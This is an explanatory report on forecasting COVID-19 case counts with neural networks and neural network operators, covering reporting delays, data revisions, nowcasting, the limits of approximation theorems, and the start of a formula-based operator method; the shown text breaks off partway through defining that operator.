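# Forecasting COVID-19 case counts with neural networks and neural network operators: methods, data problems and evaluation

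## What is being forecast, and with what kind of model

Forecasting COVID-19 cases means estimating how many infections with SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes the disease, health authorities will confirm and report in a given place over the coming days or weeks. During the pandemic, officials used such forecasts to time restrictions and allocate medical resources, according to *Behind the Model*, an explainer from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Researchers have tried many kinds of model, including neural networks, which are functions built by adding up many copies of one simple curve. All of these models predict the number of confirmed and reported infections. The actual number of infections is usually much larger, and forecasters cannot observe it.

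### From an infection to a published count

An infection goes through several stages before it appears in the case counts. The infected person may first develop symptoms. The review *Assessing changes in incubation period, serial interval, and generation time of SARS-CoV-2* pooled many studies and estimated the mean time from infection to symptoms at 6.5 days for the original virus and 3.6 days for the Omicron variant. The person then has to take a test, but many never do, or test at home and don't report the result. Harris (2022), in *Timely epidemic monitoring in the presence of reporting delays*, cites evidence that as many as 75% of infections in the Omicron wave never reached the public counts.

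The last stage runs from the test to the published figure. Harris measured this delay in New York City for August and September 2020. The city reported 4.1% of confirmed cases on the day of the test and 87% within five days, with a mean delay of 3.3 days. Including the incubation period, a case published in those months typically reflected an infection about ten days old, plus however long the person waited to get tested.

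The definition of a confirmed case also varies. The World Health Organization (WHO) accepts a positive laboratory test for the virus's genetic material, regardless of symptoms, or a positive rapid antigen test in someone who meets further clinical or exposure criteria. Countries may depart from this definition, according to WHO's *COVID-19 Cases*. In England, a positive test more than 90 days after a person's last positive test counts as a new case.

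Each case has at least two dates, the test date and the report date, and a forecaster has to know which one the table uses. The UK Health Security Agency's *COVID-19 daily new cases* assigns each case in England to the day of the first positive sample and treats the last five days as incomplete. WHO's series uses the report date. In a series by test date, counts for the latest days are always too low at first and rise as more results arrive. New York's file showed 9 cases for 21 July 2020 on that same day, 65 a day later and 132 the day after that. Counts by report date do not rise in this way, but a laboratory that sends its results in batches can produce a surge that does not reflect a rise in infections.

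Case counts can also be daily or weekly. WHO charts cases by week because some countries report every day and others every two weeks, so a daily chart would show long runs of false zeros. Weekly totals also remove the regular weekend dip.

Finally, a count may be new (cases in this period) or cumulative (all cases so far). The same prediction can have a much smaller percentage error when expressed as a cumulative count, which can mislead readers of published forecasts. Suppose a country has recorded 1,000,000 cases, a model predicts 7,000 more next week, and 14,000 are recorded. The error is 50% for new cases but only 0.7% for the cumulative total (1,007,000 predicted against 1,014,000 recorded). In this report, "case count" means new cases unless the text says otherwise.

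### Fitting, interpolating and forecasting

The horizon of a forecast is the time between the last available observation and the date being forecast. The CDC uses "short-term" for forecasts that cover roughly the next one to four weeks. Projections over months or years, which explore what would happen under stated assumptions, are called scenarios.

Papers on this subject often conflate three activities. An invented example shows how they differ. A town reports 100, 200, 400 and 800 cases in weeks 1 to 4. Many curves pass exactly through those four points, and the table shows three of them.

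| Curve through the four counts | Error in weeks 1–4 | Midway between weeks 2 and 3 | Week 5 | Week 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight segments, the last one extended | 0 | 300 | 1,200 | 2,400 |
| Cubic polynomial | 0 | 281 | 1,500 | 6,400 |
| Doubling every week | 0 | 283 | 1,600 | 12,800 |

Fitting means reproducing the observed counts, and all three curves do this perfectly. Interpolation means estimating a value between observed times, such as a seven-day total that ends in midweek. The curves differ there by less than 20 cases because observations on both sides constrain them. Forecasting is extrapolation, which means estimating values beyond the last observation. By week 8 the highest forecast is more than five times the lowest, and the four counts alone are not enough to determine which is right.

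Now suppose the wave has peaked and week 5 brings 700 cases. The curves miss by 500, 800 and 900. Repeating the last count, 800, would have missed by 100. This is the usual baseline, the simple forecast that a model has to beat to justify its complexity. The main US forecasting project used it too. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) describes the project's baseline as taking the latest week's cases as its central prediction for each of the next four weeks.

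The standard way to test a forecasting model is to use held-out data, which are observations set aside for testing and not used to build the model. Held-out data are indispensable, but a single held-out week is a very weak test. If the town's forecaster had held out week 4 and extended each kind of curve from the first three counts, the doubling curve would have predicted the count of 800 exactly and beaten the others, but it does worst in week 5.

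### One history per country

Much of the mathematical literature treats case counts as a stochastic process, which is a family of random variables $X_t$, one for each time $t$, defined on a common probability space. If the same epidemic could be run many times, the case count at week 10 would vary from run to run, and the random variable $X_{10}$ describes this variation. The complete epidemic curve from a single run is called a realization of the process.

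A country's case series is one realization of a random process, meaning one of the many courses the epidemic could have taken, and it can't be rerun. Saini and Singh (2026), in *Constructive Approximation of Random Process via Stochastic Interpolation Neural Network Operators*, write the process as $X_t(\omega)$, where $\omega$ labels the realization, and set $\omega$ to India for their COVID-19 example. The notation is sound, but it can suggest more information than one curve contains. Theorems about such processes usually bound an expected squared error, which is an average over all possible realizations and can't be calculated from a single one. Estimating probabilities therefore requires averaging over something else, such as past weeks or other countries. Averaging over past weeks assumes that the process behaved the same way in those weeks and will continue to do so. Averaging over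 countries assumes that the epidemics in India, Brazil and the United States are realizations of the same process, despite different populations, policies and testing. New variants and changes in testing make both assumptions less plausible.

### What a network can promise

The simplest neural network has one hidden layer and computes

$$N(\mathbf{x})=c_1\,\sigma(\mathbf{w}_1\cdot\mathbf{x}-\theta_1)+\dots+c_n\,\sigma(\mathbf{w}_n\cdot\mathbf{x}-\theta_n).$$

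The input $\mathbf{x}$ is a list of numbers. There are $n$ hidden units, one for each term. Unit $i$ multiplies the inputs by its weights $\mathbf{w}_i$, adds up the products, subtracts a threshold $\theta_i$ and applies a fixed activation function $\sigma$ to the result. A common choice for $\sigma$ is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The network then adds up the units' outputs, each scaled by a coefficient $c_i$. With time as the only input, each sigmoid unit contributes one smooth step up or down, and enough steps of the right height and position can approximate any continuous curve.

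The universal approximation theorem makes this exact. As Ismailov (2024), in *Addressing common misinterpretations of KART and UAT in neural network literature*, states it, take any continuous function $f$ on a compact set $K$ (for a single input, think of a closed interval of finite length) and any tolerance $\varepsilon>0$. Then some number of units and some choice of weights give

$$\max_{\mathbf{x}\in K}\,|f(\mathbf{x})-N(\mathbf{x})|<\varepsilon .$$

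For a continuous activation function $\sigma$, this holds if and only if $\sigma$ is not a polynomial, a result that Ismailov credits to Leshno, Lin, Pinkus and Schocken.

The theorem gives no reason to expect good forecasts, though papers on forecasting often cite it as one. Some continuous curve runs through any finite list of numbers, so the guarantee applies to a record of dice throws as much as to a record of infections. A close fit is no more impressive when the network is small. Ismailov gives a theorem showing that a single hidden unit, with a specially constructed sigmoid and three adjustable numbers, can follow any continuous curve on a closed interval as closely as one likes.

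The theorem's other limit is that it guarantees nothing outside the set $K$. In *Noncompact uniform universal approximation*, van Nuland (2023) points out that theorems of this kind allow errors there to grow exponentially, or faster, with the size of the input. He also notes that networks with ordinary activation functions cannot approximate $e^x$ or $\sin x$ to a uniform tolerance over the whole line. These are the simplest descriptions of an epidemic taking off and of one that returns every winter. Far to the right, every sigmoid unit has levelled off, so the network's output is nearly constant; with the popular activation $\max(0,x)$, the output becomes a straight line. Neither can keep following exponential growth or a repeating wave.

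Whether a forecast requires extrapolation depends largely on the model's input. If the input is the date, every forecast lies outside the interval used for fitting. If the input is a list of recent counts, for example from the last four weeks, and the output is the next count, then next week's input may well resemble inputs in the training data, and the network need not extrapolate. It still has to when a wave rises higher or faster than any before it. Even without extrapolation, the theorem concerns a fixed function, whereas the same four counts can precede a peak in one year and a further doubling in another.

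### The families of method, and a confusing name

This report covers four families of methods. Neural network operators are one-hidden-layer networks whose weights come from a formula applied to the observed counts, without training. Trained networks start with arbitrary weights and adjust them step by step to reduce the error on past data. Networks tied to epidemic equations must also satisfy, at least approximately, equations for how people move from susceptible to infected to recovered. Pretrained forecasting models are trained in advance on large collections of other time series, and the user applies them to case counts with little or no further training.

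Neural network operators and neural operators are different methods. In approximation theory, an operator is a rule that turns one function into another. A neural network operator uses a formula to turn a curve into an approximation of that same curve. A neural operator is a trained network that learns from examples how one function determines a different one, such as how a curve of transmission rates determines a curve of infections. Papers do not use the two names consistently. Saini and Singh, for example, at one point call their method a type of neural operator, although it has no training stage. The quickest way to tell which kind a paper uses is to check whether anything was trained, and on what.

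### From case forecasts to hospital forecasts

Research groups were applying standard time-series methods to COVID-19 case counts in 2020. *Integrating Spatiotemporal Features in LSTM for Spatially Informed COVID-19 Hospitalization Forecasting* (Wang, Ngo and colleagues, 2025) cites Benvenuto and colleagues as one example. Coordinated forecasting in the United States grew out of earlier joint work on influenza, dengue, West Nile and Ebola. In April 2020, CDC and the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub began collecting death forecasts from many teams in one format. In July they added case forecasts for the nation, the states and all 3,143 counties. A good case forecast gives more warning than a death forecast because cases are usually reported sooner after infection. CDC posted the first combined case forecasts on 6 August 2020 and stopped posting them in December 2021, after they had repeatedly failed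 during surges. The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC) opened its own hub in March 2021 and expanded it into RespiCast in November 2023. According to ECDC, RespiCast collects forecasts one to four weeks ahead for influenza-like illness, acute respiratory infection and COVID-19 indicators.

Meanwhile, case reporting was being cut back. Johns Hopkins' *COVID-19 data*, which had supplied the US hub's case counts, ended on 10 March 2023. CDC discontinued national aggregate case counts on 11 May 2023, when the US public health emergency expired. In *COVID-19 Surveillance After Expiration of the Public Health Emergency Declaration*, Silk, Scobie and colleagues (2023) explain that the counts had become less representative of actual infections as laboratory testing fell and home testing spread. Reported laboratory tests had dropped from about 17.4 million a week in January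 2022 to under 1 million by late April 2023. On 25 August 2023, WHO told member states they no longer needed to send daily figures. In December, UKHSA (2023) announced that its new dashboard would show data only by date of event, no longer by date of publication.

Hospital admissions replaced cases in official US monitoring, and the US hub now forecasts admissions. CDC favors them because hospitals report them widely, they are common enough to model while deaths are often too rare, and a hospital that expects a surge can add staff or postpone operations. In June 2025 the hub also began accepting forecasts of the share of emergency department visits due to COVID-19, which tends to move a week or two ahead of admissions.

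In its update of 16 October 2026, CDC's *COVID-19 Ensemble Forecasts* combined 13 hospital admission forecasts from 12 groups. The combined forecast for the week ending 24 October was about 3,600 new admissions nationally, with a 95% prediction interval (a range meant to contain the outcome 95 times in 100) of 2,500 to 5,800. The central forecast for the share of emergency visits due to COVID-19 was 0.4%. Admissions data also have gaps. Fewer than 80% of US hospitals had reported for the most recent week, and CDC shows no data for May to October 2024, when mandatory reporting had lapsed.

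Some countries still report case counts to WHO. For the four weeks to 26 July 2026, 55 countries reported 34,248 new cases, nearly double the 17,714 from 59 countries in the previous four weeks. Our World in Data still republishes the WHO series as *Weekly confirmed COVID-19 cases*, last updated on 5 December 2026. But WHO warns that these figures do not accurately represent infection rates because so little testing is done, and a country missing from the table may have many uncounted infections.

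A new method for forecasting case counts is therefore likely to be tested on old data. Saini and Singh tested theirs on series from 2020 in a paper dated January 2026. A file downloaded today includes any corrections countries have made since, so it may differ from the data forecasters had in 2020.

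## Preparing the counts: reporting noise and later revisions

Published case counts reflect both the epidemic and the way laboratories and health offices report cases. A network trained on these counts will learn both, and some reporting patterns look exactly like the rapid growth of an epidemic. Arithmetic can remove part of this noise. Removing the rest requires information from outside the data, usually an announcement by the health authority, and sometimes none has been published.

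### Weekdays and holidays

Most daily series have a weekly pattern. *Learning from the past* (Morel, Morel and Alvarez, 2023) describes French counts that fall well short at weekends and peak on Mondays to make up the shortfall. These weekly swings get larger as a wave grows. The pattern also differs between countries, which makes it harder to train one model on several countries at once.

Weekly totals remove the weekly reporting cycle but replace seven observations with one, and a forecaster working on a Thursday has to wait for the week to finish or ignore its first days. A seven-day moving average keeps the daily spacing, but neighbouring values share six of their seven days, so the series contains much less information than the same number of independent values would.

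A trailing seven-day moving average covers a day and the six days before it, so it describes the epidemic as it stood about three days earlier. If cases double every week, this average is 24% below the current level. A centred average covers the day and three days on either side, and under the same growth it is only 2% too high. Centred averages are suitable for describing a past wave, but in a forecasting study they give the model counts from after the forecast date, which would not have been available when the forecast was made.

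Morel and colleagues use a more careful method. Their program, EpiInvert, multiplies each day's count by a weekday correction factor $q_t$. It estimates the factors from the data, penalizes large differences between factors a week apart, and requires the corrected counts to add up to the original total over the last 56 days. The model then forecasts the smooth curve, and dividing that forecast by these factors gives a forecast of the jagged counts that the authority will publish. However, each new day of data changes the smoothed values for earlier days. In the German series of May 2022, a sharp drop just after the forecast date lowered the smoothed curve for earlier days, leaving a visible gap between the forecast and the recalculated history.

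Another option is to keep the weekly pattern in the data and give the model the day of the week as an input. *Investigating Forecasting Models for Pandemic Infections Using Heterogeneous Data Sources* (Komodromos, Malialis and Kolios, 2025) did this for daily cases in Cyprus and found that it improved the predictions. For one model, the paper also subtracted the value seven days earlier from certain outside predictors. Applied to case counts, this differencing removes a stable weekly pattern, but an error in one day's count then affects two values, that day's and, with the opposite sign, the one a week later.

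Holidays delay reporting as weekends do, but weekday factors miss them, and weekly totals can turn the delay into a false wave. For example, if an epidemic has a steady 7,000 cases a week and a holiday closure at laboratories pushes 1,500 results into the following week, the weekly totals are 5,500 and then 8,500. That is a rise of 55% with no change in the epidemic. Adding the two weeks together gives the right level but means a longer wait. Including a holiday marker in the model's inputs avoids the wait, but three years of data contain only three Christmases from which to estimate its effect.

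### A backlog that looked like growth

In the autumn of 2020 England lost almost 16,000 positive tests from its daily figures and then published them over one weekend. The records had passed through an Excel spreadsheet, which cut off everything beyond its row limit, as Fetzer and Graeber (2020), in *Does Contact Tracing Work?*, explain. Public Health England's *PHE statement on delayed reporting of COVID-19 cases* (2020) put the number of missing cases at 15,841, all from 25 September to 2 October. (Findlater, Pierotti and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the impact on health outcomes of an event*, later counted 15,861.)

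The loss was not visible in the published UK totals. ITV News' *Covid* (2020) lists 7,143 cases on Tuesday 29 September, then 7,108, 6,914 and 6,968 over the next three days. Anyone forecasting on that Friday would have seen a plateau. BBC's *Covid* then reports 12,872 cases on Saturday and 22,961 on Sunday. The count had more than tripled in two days, and a model that continued at that rate would have predicted about 75,700 cases for Tuesday.

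Public Health England also stated that 11,968 of the missing cases should have appeared between 30 September and 2 October, which is enough information to move the backlog to roughly the right dates.

| Publication dates, 2020 | UK cases per day as published | UK cases per day with the backlog moved back |
|---|---|---|
| 25–29 September | 5,959 | 6,734 |
| 30 September–2 October | 6,997 | 10,986 |
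| 3–4 October | 17,917 | 9,996 |

The increase was real, but it happened in midweek, when the published figures seemed to plateau. Over the weekend, the published figures rose sharply while the corrected count fell by 9%, about what one might expect for a weekend. A forecaster who trusted the published series would have underestimated growth on Friday and overestimated it on Sunday.

The common remedies work badly here. One popular outlier rule takes the median of a week's counts and each day's distance from it, then flags any day whose distance is more than, say, five times the median distance. For Monday 28 September to Sunday 4 October, the median is 7,108 and the median distance is 194. The rule flags Saturday and Sunday, but also Monday, when the count was low only because it followed a weekend. If the rule then replaces the flagged values with the median, the false plateau lasts two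 more days and the record loses 15,841 real infections. The rule would also flag the first days of a genuine surge.

Spreading the backlog in proportion to the published counts preserves the total, but it is a last resort for when the authority gives no dates for the missing cases. It raises every day from 25 September to 2 October by 31%, which gives 9,141 for Friday 2 October. The true figure was 11,754, because the backlog was heaviest at the end of the period. The Times & Star, a local newspaper, reported that 4,786 cases were missing on that Friday alone. Multiplying every day by the same number also preserves the plateau in the published counts.

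A weekly total, however, nearly solves the problem. The total from Monday to Sunday is 68,010, at most 6% too high, because the agency released most of the missing cases in the week they were due. This timing was lucky, because if the agency had released them the following Monday, one week's total would have been far too low and the next far too high.

When cases are counted by test date, late results are added to the day of the test, so the series corrects itself. PA News' *What the daily figures on new Covid-19 cases do* gives the seven-day average for 1 October, after the correction, as 8,688 by test date and 6,260 by report date. The report-date series keeps its spike permanently. The government's dashboard carried a note that the figures for 3 and 4 October were "artificially high", but people who download the numbers years later may never see it.

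### Changed definitions and negative counts

On 12 February 2020 Hubei, the Chinese province at the centre of the first outbreak, reported 14,840 new cases. The Straits Times' *Sudden surge* (2020) gives 2,097 and 1,638 for the two days before. The province had just widened its definition of a case to include patients whom doctors had diagnosed from symptoms and chest scans without a positive laboratory test. Xinhua's *China's Hubei reports jump in new cases of COVID-19* (2020) puts 13,332 of the day's cases in this group. According to *Disease burden and clinical severity of the first pandemic wave of COVID-19*, Hubei adopted the wider definition because it lacked the laboratory capacity to test everyone, and used it for only a week.

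WHO continued to count only laboratory-confirmed cases. Its *Coronavirus disease 2019 (COVID-19) Situation Report* (2020) for 13 February gives 1,820 new cases for the whole of China, compared with 2,022 in the previous day's report and 1,998 in the next day's. New cases that day therefore either jumped ninefold or dipped slightly, depending on the case definition.

The Hubei jump looks just like the English one on a chart, but the English cases could be moved back to their known earlier dates, while a new case definition also changes the counts that follow. *Basic reproduction number and predicted trends of coronavirus disease 2019 epidemic* gives China's running total of clinically diagnosed cases as 13,332, then 15,384, then 16,522, so the new category added 2,052 and 1,138 cases on the next two days. Part of the first day's figure was probably also a backlog of patients already listed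 as suspected cases. WHO formally asked China when these cases had occurred, because without that information they can't be assigned to the correct days.

*Control strategies against COVID-19 in China* notes that many modellers avoided the problem by ending their data before 13 February. That paper instead overrode one of its model's reporting parameters for Wuhan on that day only, which let the analysis continue into March. Both solutions depend on hindsight. A forecaster working on 13 February could have kept to one case definition, as WHO did, but this would have left out real patients while the laboratories were overwhelmed.

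Corrections can also push a count below zero. Many files derive new cases by subtracting yesterday's cumulative total from today's. Suppose a country has recorded 50,000 cases, then finds 300 new ones and deletes 1,200 duplicates. The total drops to 49,100, and the daily count becomes −900. Morel and colleagues warn of such sudden changes, in both directions, in the Johns Hopkins counts they used. The usual quick fix is to replace the −900 with zero, but this hides the 300 new cases and leaves all 1,200 duplicates in the history. If the authority reports when it counted the duplicates, the forecaster should subtract them from those days. If it doesn't, subtracting them proportionally over the likely period is a guess, but it is better than replacing the negative count with zero.

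### Zeros, gaps and unseen infections

Some series consist mostly of zeros. In *EpiCastBench* (Panja, Li and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 40 epidemic data sets for comparing forecasting methods, 75% of the daily counts for China's provinces between January and December 2020 were zero, compared with 0.09% for India's states. Panja and colleagues left vector autoregression, a standard linear model for several related series, out of their comparison because long runs of zeros made its estimates unreliable. Using weekly totals or larger regions reduces the number of zeros but loses local detail.

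A zero may also mean that nobody reported a count. A network trained on a false zero followed by a doubled count learns a drop and rebound that never happened. Of the 21 COVID-19 data sets in the collection, only those for Australia (57), the Czech Republic (11) and Colombia (1) list any missing values. The other 18 may be complete, or an earlier user may have replaced missing values with zeros.

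Panja and colleagues fill gaps by carrying the last value forward. This does little harm for an isolated gap in a smooth weekly series, but in a daily series it can replace a missing Monday with Sunday's low count. It can also count cases twice. If a region has 100 cases a day, skips a day and then reports 200 for both, carrying forward gives 100 and 200, or 300 cases where there were 200. Splitting the 200 between the two days is correct. Carrying a value forward is worst at the end of the series, because it creates a plateau just where the forecast begins.

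The hardest fault to see is a change in the share of infections that testing detects. If $I_t$ is the number of new infections and $p_t$ is the share that ends up in the counts, then, ignoring delays, the case count is $C_t = p_t I_t$. If infections rise by 25% while the share falls from 30% to 24%, the count stays flat. *Transmission dynamics and control measures of COVID-19 outbreak in China* estimates that mainland China detected 3.5% of cases (1.7–8.3%) before 19 January 2020 and 36.6% (26.1–55.4%) afterwards. The ranges are wide, but on the central estimates, the count would have risen tenfold even if the number of infections had stayed constant.

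Later in the pandemic, the share of cases that were reported tended to fall. The UK stopped providing free home tests and closed its public test sites on 1 April 2022. *A 12-month projection to September 2022 of the COVID-19 epidemic* had predicted that laboratory PCR tests would confirm 26% of cases. The actual figure was 21%, and the paper attributes the shortfall to a growing reliance on home tests.

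No smoothing method can separate $p_t$ from $I_t$, because the counts contain only their product. Separating them requires other data, such as the number of tests, hospital admissions, or surveys that test a random sample of people. During the English spreadsheet episode, a BBC correspondent pointed to two surveys unaffected by the error, the Office for National Statistics survey and Imperial College's React study, which suggested slower growth than experts had feared a few weeks earlier. Someone forecasting case counts rather than infections doesn't need to separate the two, as long as the detected share stays steady over the horizon and close to its value in the training data. After a big change in testing policy, it may be best to drop the older data, even though that leaves a shorter history.

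### Logs and square roots

Case counts range from single digits to hundreds of thousands, and a network trained on raw counts mostly learns to fit the peaks. Komodromos and colleagues therefore took logarithms of the infection data, both inputs and prediction targets. On a log scale, steady exponential growth becomes a straight line, and a 10% error is the same size in a quiet week as at a peak.

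The logarithm of zero is undefined, so the usual choice is $\log(1+y)$. This exaggerates changes in small counts, so that a step from 0 to 1 case becomes as large as a step from 999 to 1,999. The square root exaggerates them less, turning the first step into 1 and the second into about 13. It also suits counts whose variance is close to their mean, as with purely random arrivals, because it makes the noise roughly equal at all levels. Real case counts usually vary more than that. Neither transform is defined for negative counts, so negative corrections must be removed first.

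Converting forecasts from the log scale back to counts also tends to underestimate the mean. A network trained to minimize squared error on the log scale predicts the average logarithm, which converts to a count near the median rather than the mean. If the errors on the log scale follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5, the mean is 13% higher than the median. This may not matter for one region, but adding up the converted forecasts for fifty regions will tend to give too low a national total.

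### Why the latest days are wrong, and how to keep the evidence

In a series by test date, the counts for the last few days are incomplete, so the curve bends down at the end even when the epidemic is growing, as *Recommendations for the analysis of leading indicators in epidemic surveillance* warns. Errors in these counts are especially harmful to a neural network's forecast, because the most recent counts usually influence it most. Old data doesn't contain this bend, because its counts are already complete, so a model trained on it will forecast as if cases were really falling.

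Proper training requires the old, incomplete numbers, but most health authorities overwrite them. The Delphi group at Carnegie Mellon University has archived them since April 2020 in its Epidata service. *An open repository of real-time COVID-19 indicators* (Reinhart, Brooks and colleagues, 2021) describes how the archive works. Each record has two dates, the day the events took place and the "issue date" on which Delphi published that value. A revision adds a new record without replacing the old one. New York City's count for 21 July 2020, which grew from 9 to 65 to 132 over three days, would have three records with the same event date and different issue dates.

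A user can then request the data "as of" a given day. For each event date, the archive returns the latest value issued up to that day. The query for 22 July returns 65. Without an "as of" date, the archive returns the newest value. That is convenient for drawing a chart but wrong for testing a forecasting method on past data, because the value may include revisions made after the forecast date. A data vintage is the complete table as it stood on one date.

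To build a training set, the forecaster repeats the query for many past dates. The inputs for each date are the counts as of that date, including the latest, incomplete ones, and the target is the count after it has settled. Reinhart and colleagues recommend training on early versions because the model will receive early versions when it is in use. They also warn that testing on finalized data makes a model look better than it is. Their archive also tracks sources that don't keep a revision history, including the Johns Hopkins counts.

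### Estimating the final count

Nowcasting means estimating what the count for a recent day will be once all the reports are in. Write $N_t(d)$ for the count for day $t$ as it stands $d$ days after its first publication, and $\pi(d)$ for the fraction of the final count that has usually arrived by then. The simplest estimate is

$$\hat N_t(\infty)=\frac{N_t(d)}{\pi(d)}.$$

Suppose past data vintages show that 20% of a day's final count is reported on the first day, 50% by the second, 80% by the third, 95% by the fourth and 100% by the fifth. The second column shows the counts a hypothetical city has on Friday evening.

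| Day | Reported by Friday | Fraction usually in | Estimated final count | Approximate 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 800 | 100% | 800 | 0 |
| Tuesday | 836 | 95% | 880 | ±13 |
| Wednesday | 776 | 80% | 970 | ±31 |
| Thursday | 530 | 50% | 1,060 | ±64 |
| Friday | 234 | 20% | 1,170 | ±134 |

The reported counts fall by 72% between Tuesday and Friday, while the estimated final counts rise by about 10% a day. The margins come from a formula in *Addressing delayed case reporting in infectious disease forecast modeling* (Beesley, Osthus and Del Valle, 2022), which gives the variance of the final count as $N_t(d)\,|1-\pi(d)|/\pi(d)^2$. The formula treats the fractions $\pi(d)$ as exactly right, which is optimistic. If the laboratories had worked faster than usual and delivered 25% of Friday's results, Friday's final count would be 936 and cases would have fallen since Thursday.

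The accuracy of the correction depends on these fractions, which Beesley and colleagues estimate by adding up the early counts over many past weeks and dividing by the sum of the final counts. Averaging the weekly ratios instead gave erratic results in their simulations. They also propose a "local" estimate for times when reporting habits change. It uses only the last few weeks and compares each week's count at a given age with its current count. Since the current counts are not final either, the local estimate corrects too little, but it doesn't depend on how laboratories reported last year.

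The fraction can exceed 100%. Vermont's reports of flu-like illness in the 2017–18 season often shrank over time because the first figures included cases that were later removed. The formula still works when this happens, and it scales the count down.

Beesley and colleagues compared several ways of using the fractions. Rescaling divides the counts by the fractions, as in the table, and treats the results as data. The offset method puts the fraction inside the forecasting model. Imputation draws several plausible final counts, makes a forecast from each and combines the forecasts, so the result reflects the uncertainty about Friday's count. Exclusion drops the last one to three weeks of data.

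They tested these methods on dengue and flu-like illness, not on COVID-19. The dengue data contained over 53,000 cases in Puerto Rico from 1990 to 2009, with only about 5% reported in the first week. The data on flu-like illness covered the United States from 2010 to 2019, with 70–90% of cases reported immediately. For each week, they reconstructed the data available at the time and predicted the final counts for that week and for one and four weeks ahead. They used a standard autoregressive model and a Bayesian model called Inferno.

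Without correction, the 95% prediction intervals contained the outcome only 2–60% of the time. Rescaling, offsets and imputation all raised that share for dengue and for national flu-like illness, with similar or smaller errors. For dengue, imputation reached nearly 90% but rescaling only around 65%, because rescaling treats estimated counts as exact. Excluding recent weeks helped with dengue but not with the flu data, where the discarded counts were already mostly complete.

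Correction worked less well for individual US states. Some had changed their reporting substantially from one season to the next, so last season's fractions were a poor guide. With Inferno, the uncorrected data gave better forecasts on average than any correction. The simulations of Beesley and colleagues show why. When first-week reporting improved from 5% to 50%, a correction that still divided by 5% inflated the newest count about tenfold, and the intervals contained the outcome as little as 10% of the time. When reporting worsened, the old fractions corrected too little, but this was still better than no correction. The local estimate did well in both cases.

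They therefore consider it safer to correct too little than far too much, and advise discarding the newest counts only when first reports contain less than about half of the final number. The daily New York figures from 2020 contained 4.1% of the final number on the day of the test and 87% within five days, so a forecaster there might have dropped the newest day and rescaled the days before it. But COVID-19 laboratories changed speed much more often than dengue clinics did, so the local estimate is probably the better starting point.

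### A neural network for revisions

In *Back2Future*, Kamarthi, Rodríguez and Prakash (2021) made an early attempt to solve the whole problem with a neural network. They saved weekly versions of 21 COVID-19 signals for the 50 US states, including positive tests, hospital admissions, mobility and symptom surveys, and tracked how each value changed after publication. Half of the signals changed by an average of 32% or more. Values took about four weeks to settle within 5% of their final level. The revision histories followed five typical patterns that recurred across states and signals, so past revisions to one signal could help predict revisions to another.

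Back2Future uses those similarities to adjust an existing model's forecasts without needing access to the model's inner workings. It first links signals with similar revision histories in a graph. A recurrent network, which processes a sequence one step at a time, then summarizes the histories along those links, and another summarizes the model's earlier forecasts and the revisions to the target. A last stage combines the summaries into a correction. Kamarthi and colleagues tested the method on held-out data from January to July 2021, where it improved leading models from the US forecast hub, including the hub's combined forecast, by 6.65% to 11.24%.

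The network predicted deaths one to four weeks ahead. First reports of deaths were off by only about 5% on average, so most of the revisions it learned from were in the other signals. It is not known whether it would do as well for case counts. The method also needs months of saved earlier versions of the data from many places, which a forecaster in a new epidemic will not have, whereas dividing by a reporting fraction needs only a few weeks of saved files.

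### The order of work

The order matters because each step changes the input to the next. Backlogs have to be removed before nowcasting. If a laboratory in the invented city delivers a backlog of 100 cases on Friday, dividing by 20% turns them into 500 new ones. Nowcasting has to come before averaging, because a seven-day average mixes complete days with incomplete ones and no single fraction can correct the result. Logarithms come last, because the sum of seven logs is not the log of a weekly total.

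| Step | What to do | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Choose the source, the place and the case definition. Take the data vintage for the forecast date. | Issue date, test date or report date, definition, an untouched copy of the file |
| 2 | Separate true zeros from missing days. | Every gap, and how it was filled |
| 3 | Move backlogs and corrections to their proper dates, using only what the authority had announced by the forecast date. | Old value, new value, announcement and its date |
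| 4 | Mark changes in definition and testing, and decide where the training data should start. | Date and nature of each change |
| 5 | Nowcast the incomplete days or drop them. | Reporting fractions, the weeks used to estimate them, days dropped |
| 6 | Remove the weekday rhythm with weekly totals, trailing averages or weekday factors. | Window length and direction, or the factors |
| 7 | Apply a log or square root. | The formula, including any constant added |

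The forecast then goes through steps 7 and 6 in reverse, so that it predicts the count the authority will publish rather than a smoothed version of it. Anyone who tests the model on past dates has to repeat the whole sequence for each date. For the morning of 2 October 2020, England's plateau has to stay in the data, because nobody yet knew that it was false.

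## Neural network operators: approximating a case curve by formula

A neural network operator is the quickest way to turn a cleaned case series into a neural network. It uses the counts at chosen times, called nodes, as the network's coefficients. Mathematicians can prove how closely the network follows the curve between the nodes. Several papers apply these operators to COVID-19 case counts, and Saini and Singh call the resulting curves predictions. Whether the curves are predictions depends on the values the formula gives for times after the last node.

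### From bell curves to interpolation

The universal approximation theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but its early proofs gave no method for finding them. Costarelli and Piconi (2024), in *Implementation of neural network operators with applications to remote sensing data*, give this as the reason for developing operators. Cardaliaguet and Euvrard (1992), in *Approximation of a function and its derivative with a neural network*, provided an explicit formula that uses bell-shaped activation functions, and described it as noise resistant. When a bell spans many nodes, the formula averages the values at those nodes, so errors in single values partly cancel.

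George Anastassiou then worked out how fast such formulas converge. His main tool was the modulus of continuity $\omega(f,h)$, the largest change in the curve $f$ over any stretch of length $h$ or less. If a curve can't change much between neighbouring nodes, a formula built from its values at the nodes can't be far wrong between them. *Univariate error function based neural network approximation* (2014), a typical example of his work, gives an error bound for curves of bounded slope that shrinks like $n^{-\alpha}$ as the number of nodes $n$ grows. The exponent $\alpha$ can be any number below 1, and the proof uses it to separate near nodes from far ones.

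Costarelli and Spigler (2013), in *Approximation results for neural network operators activated by sigmoidal functions*, extended the convergence results to several common activations, including the logistic function and the straight-sided ramp function. Costarelli's *Interpolation by neural network operators activated by ramp functions* (2014) instead gave a formula that passes exactly through the given values. Such a formula also reproduces any errors in those values, so it loses the noise resistance of the 1992 work. Saini and Singh start from this interpolating approach and replace the fixed values with random variables.

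### The operator and its ramp

Saini and Singh divide the period from 0 to $T$ into $n$ equal steps of length $\delta=T/n$, with nodes $t_k=k\delta$. Their operator is

$$S_n(X,t)=\sum_{k=0}^{n}X_{t_k}\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{2m}{\delta}(t-t_k)\right),\qquad \varphi(u)=\eta(u+m)-\eta(u-m).$$

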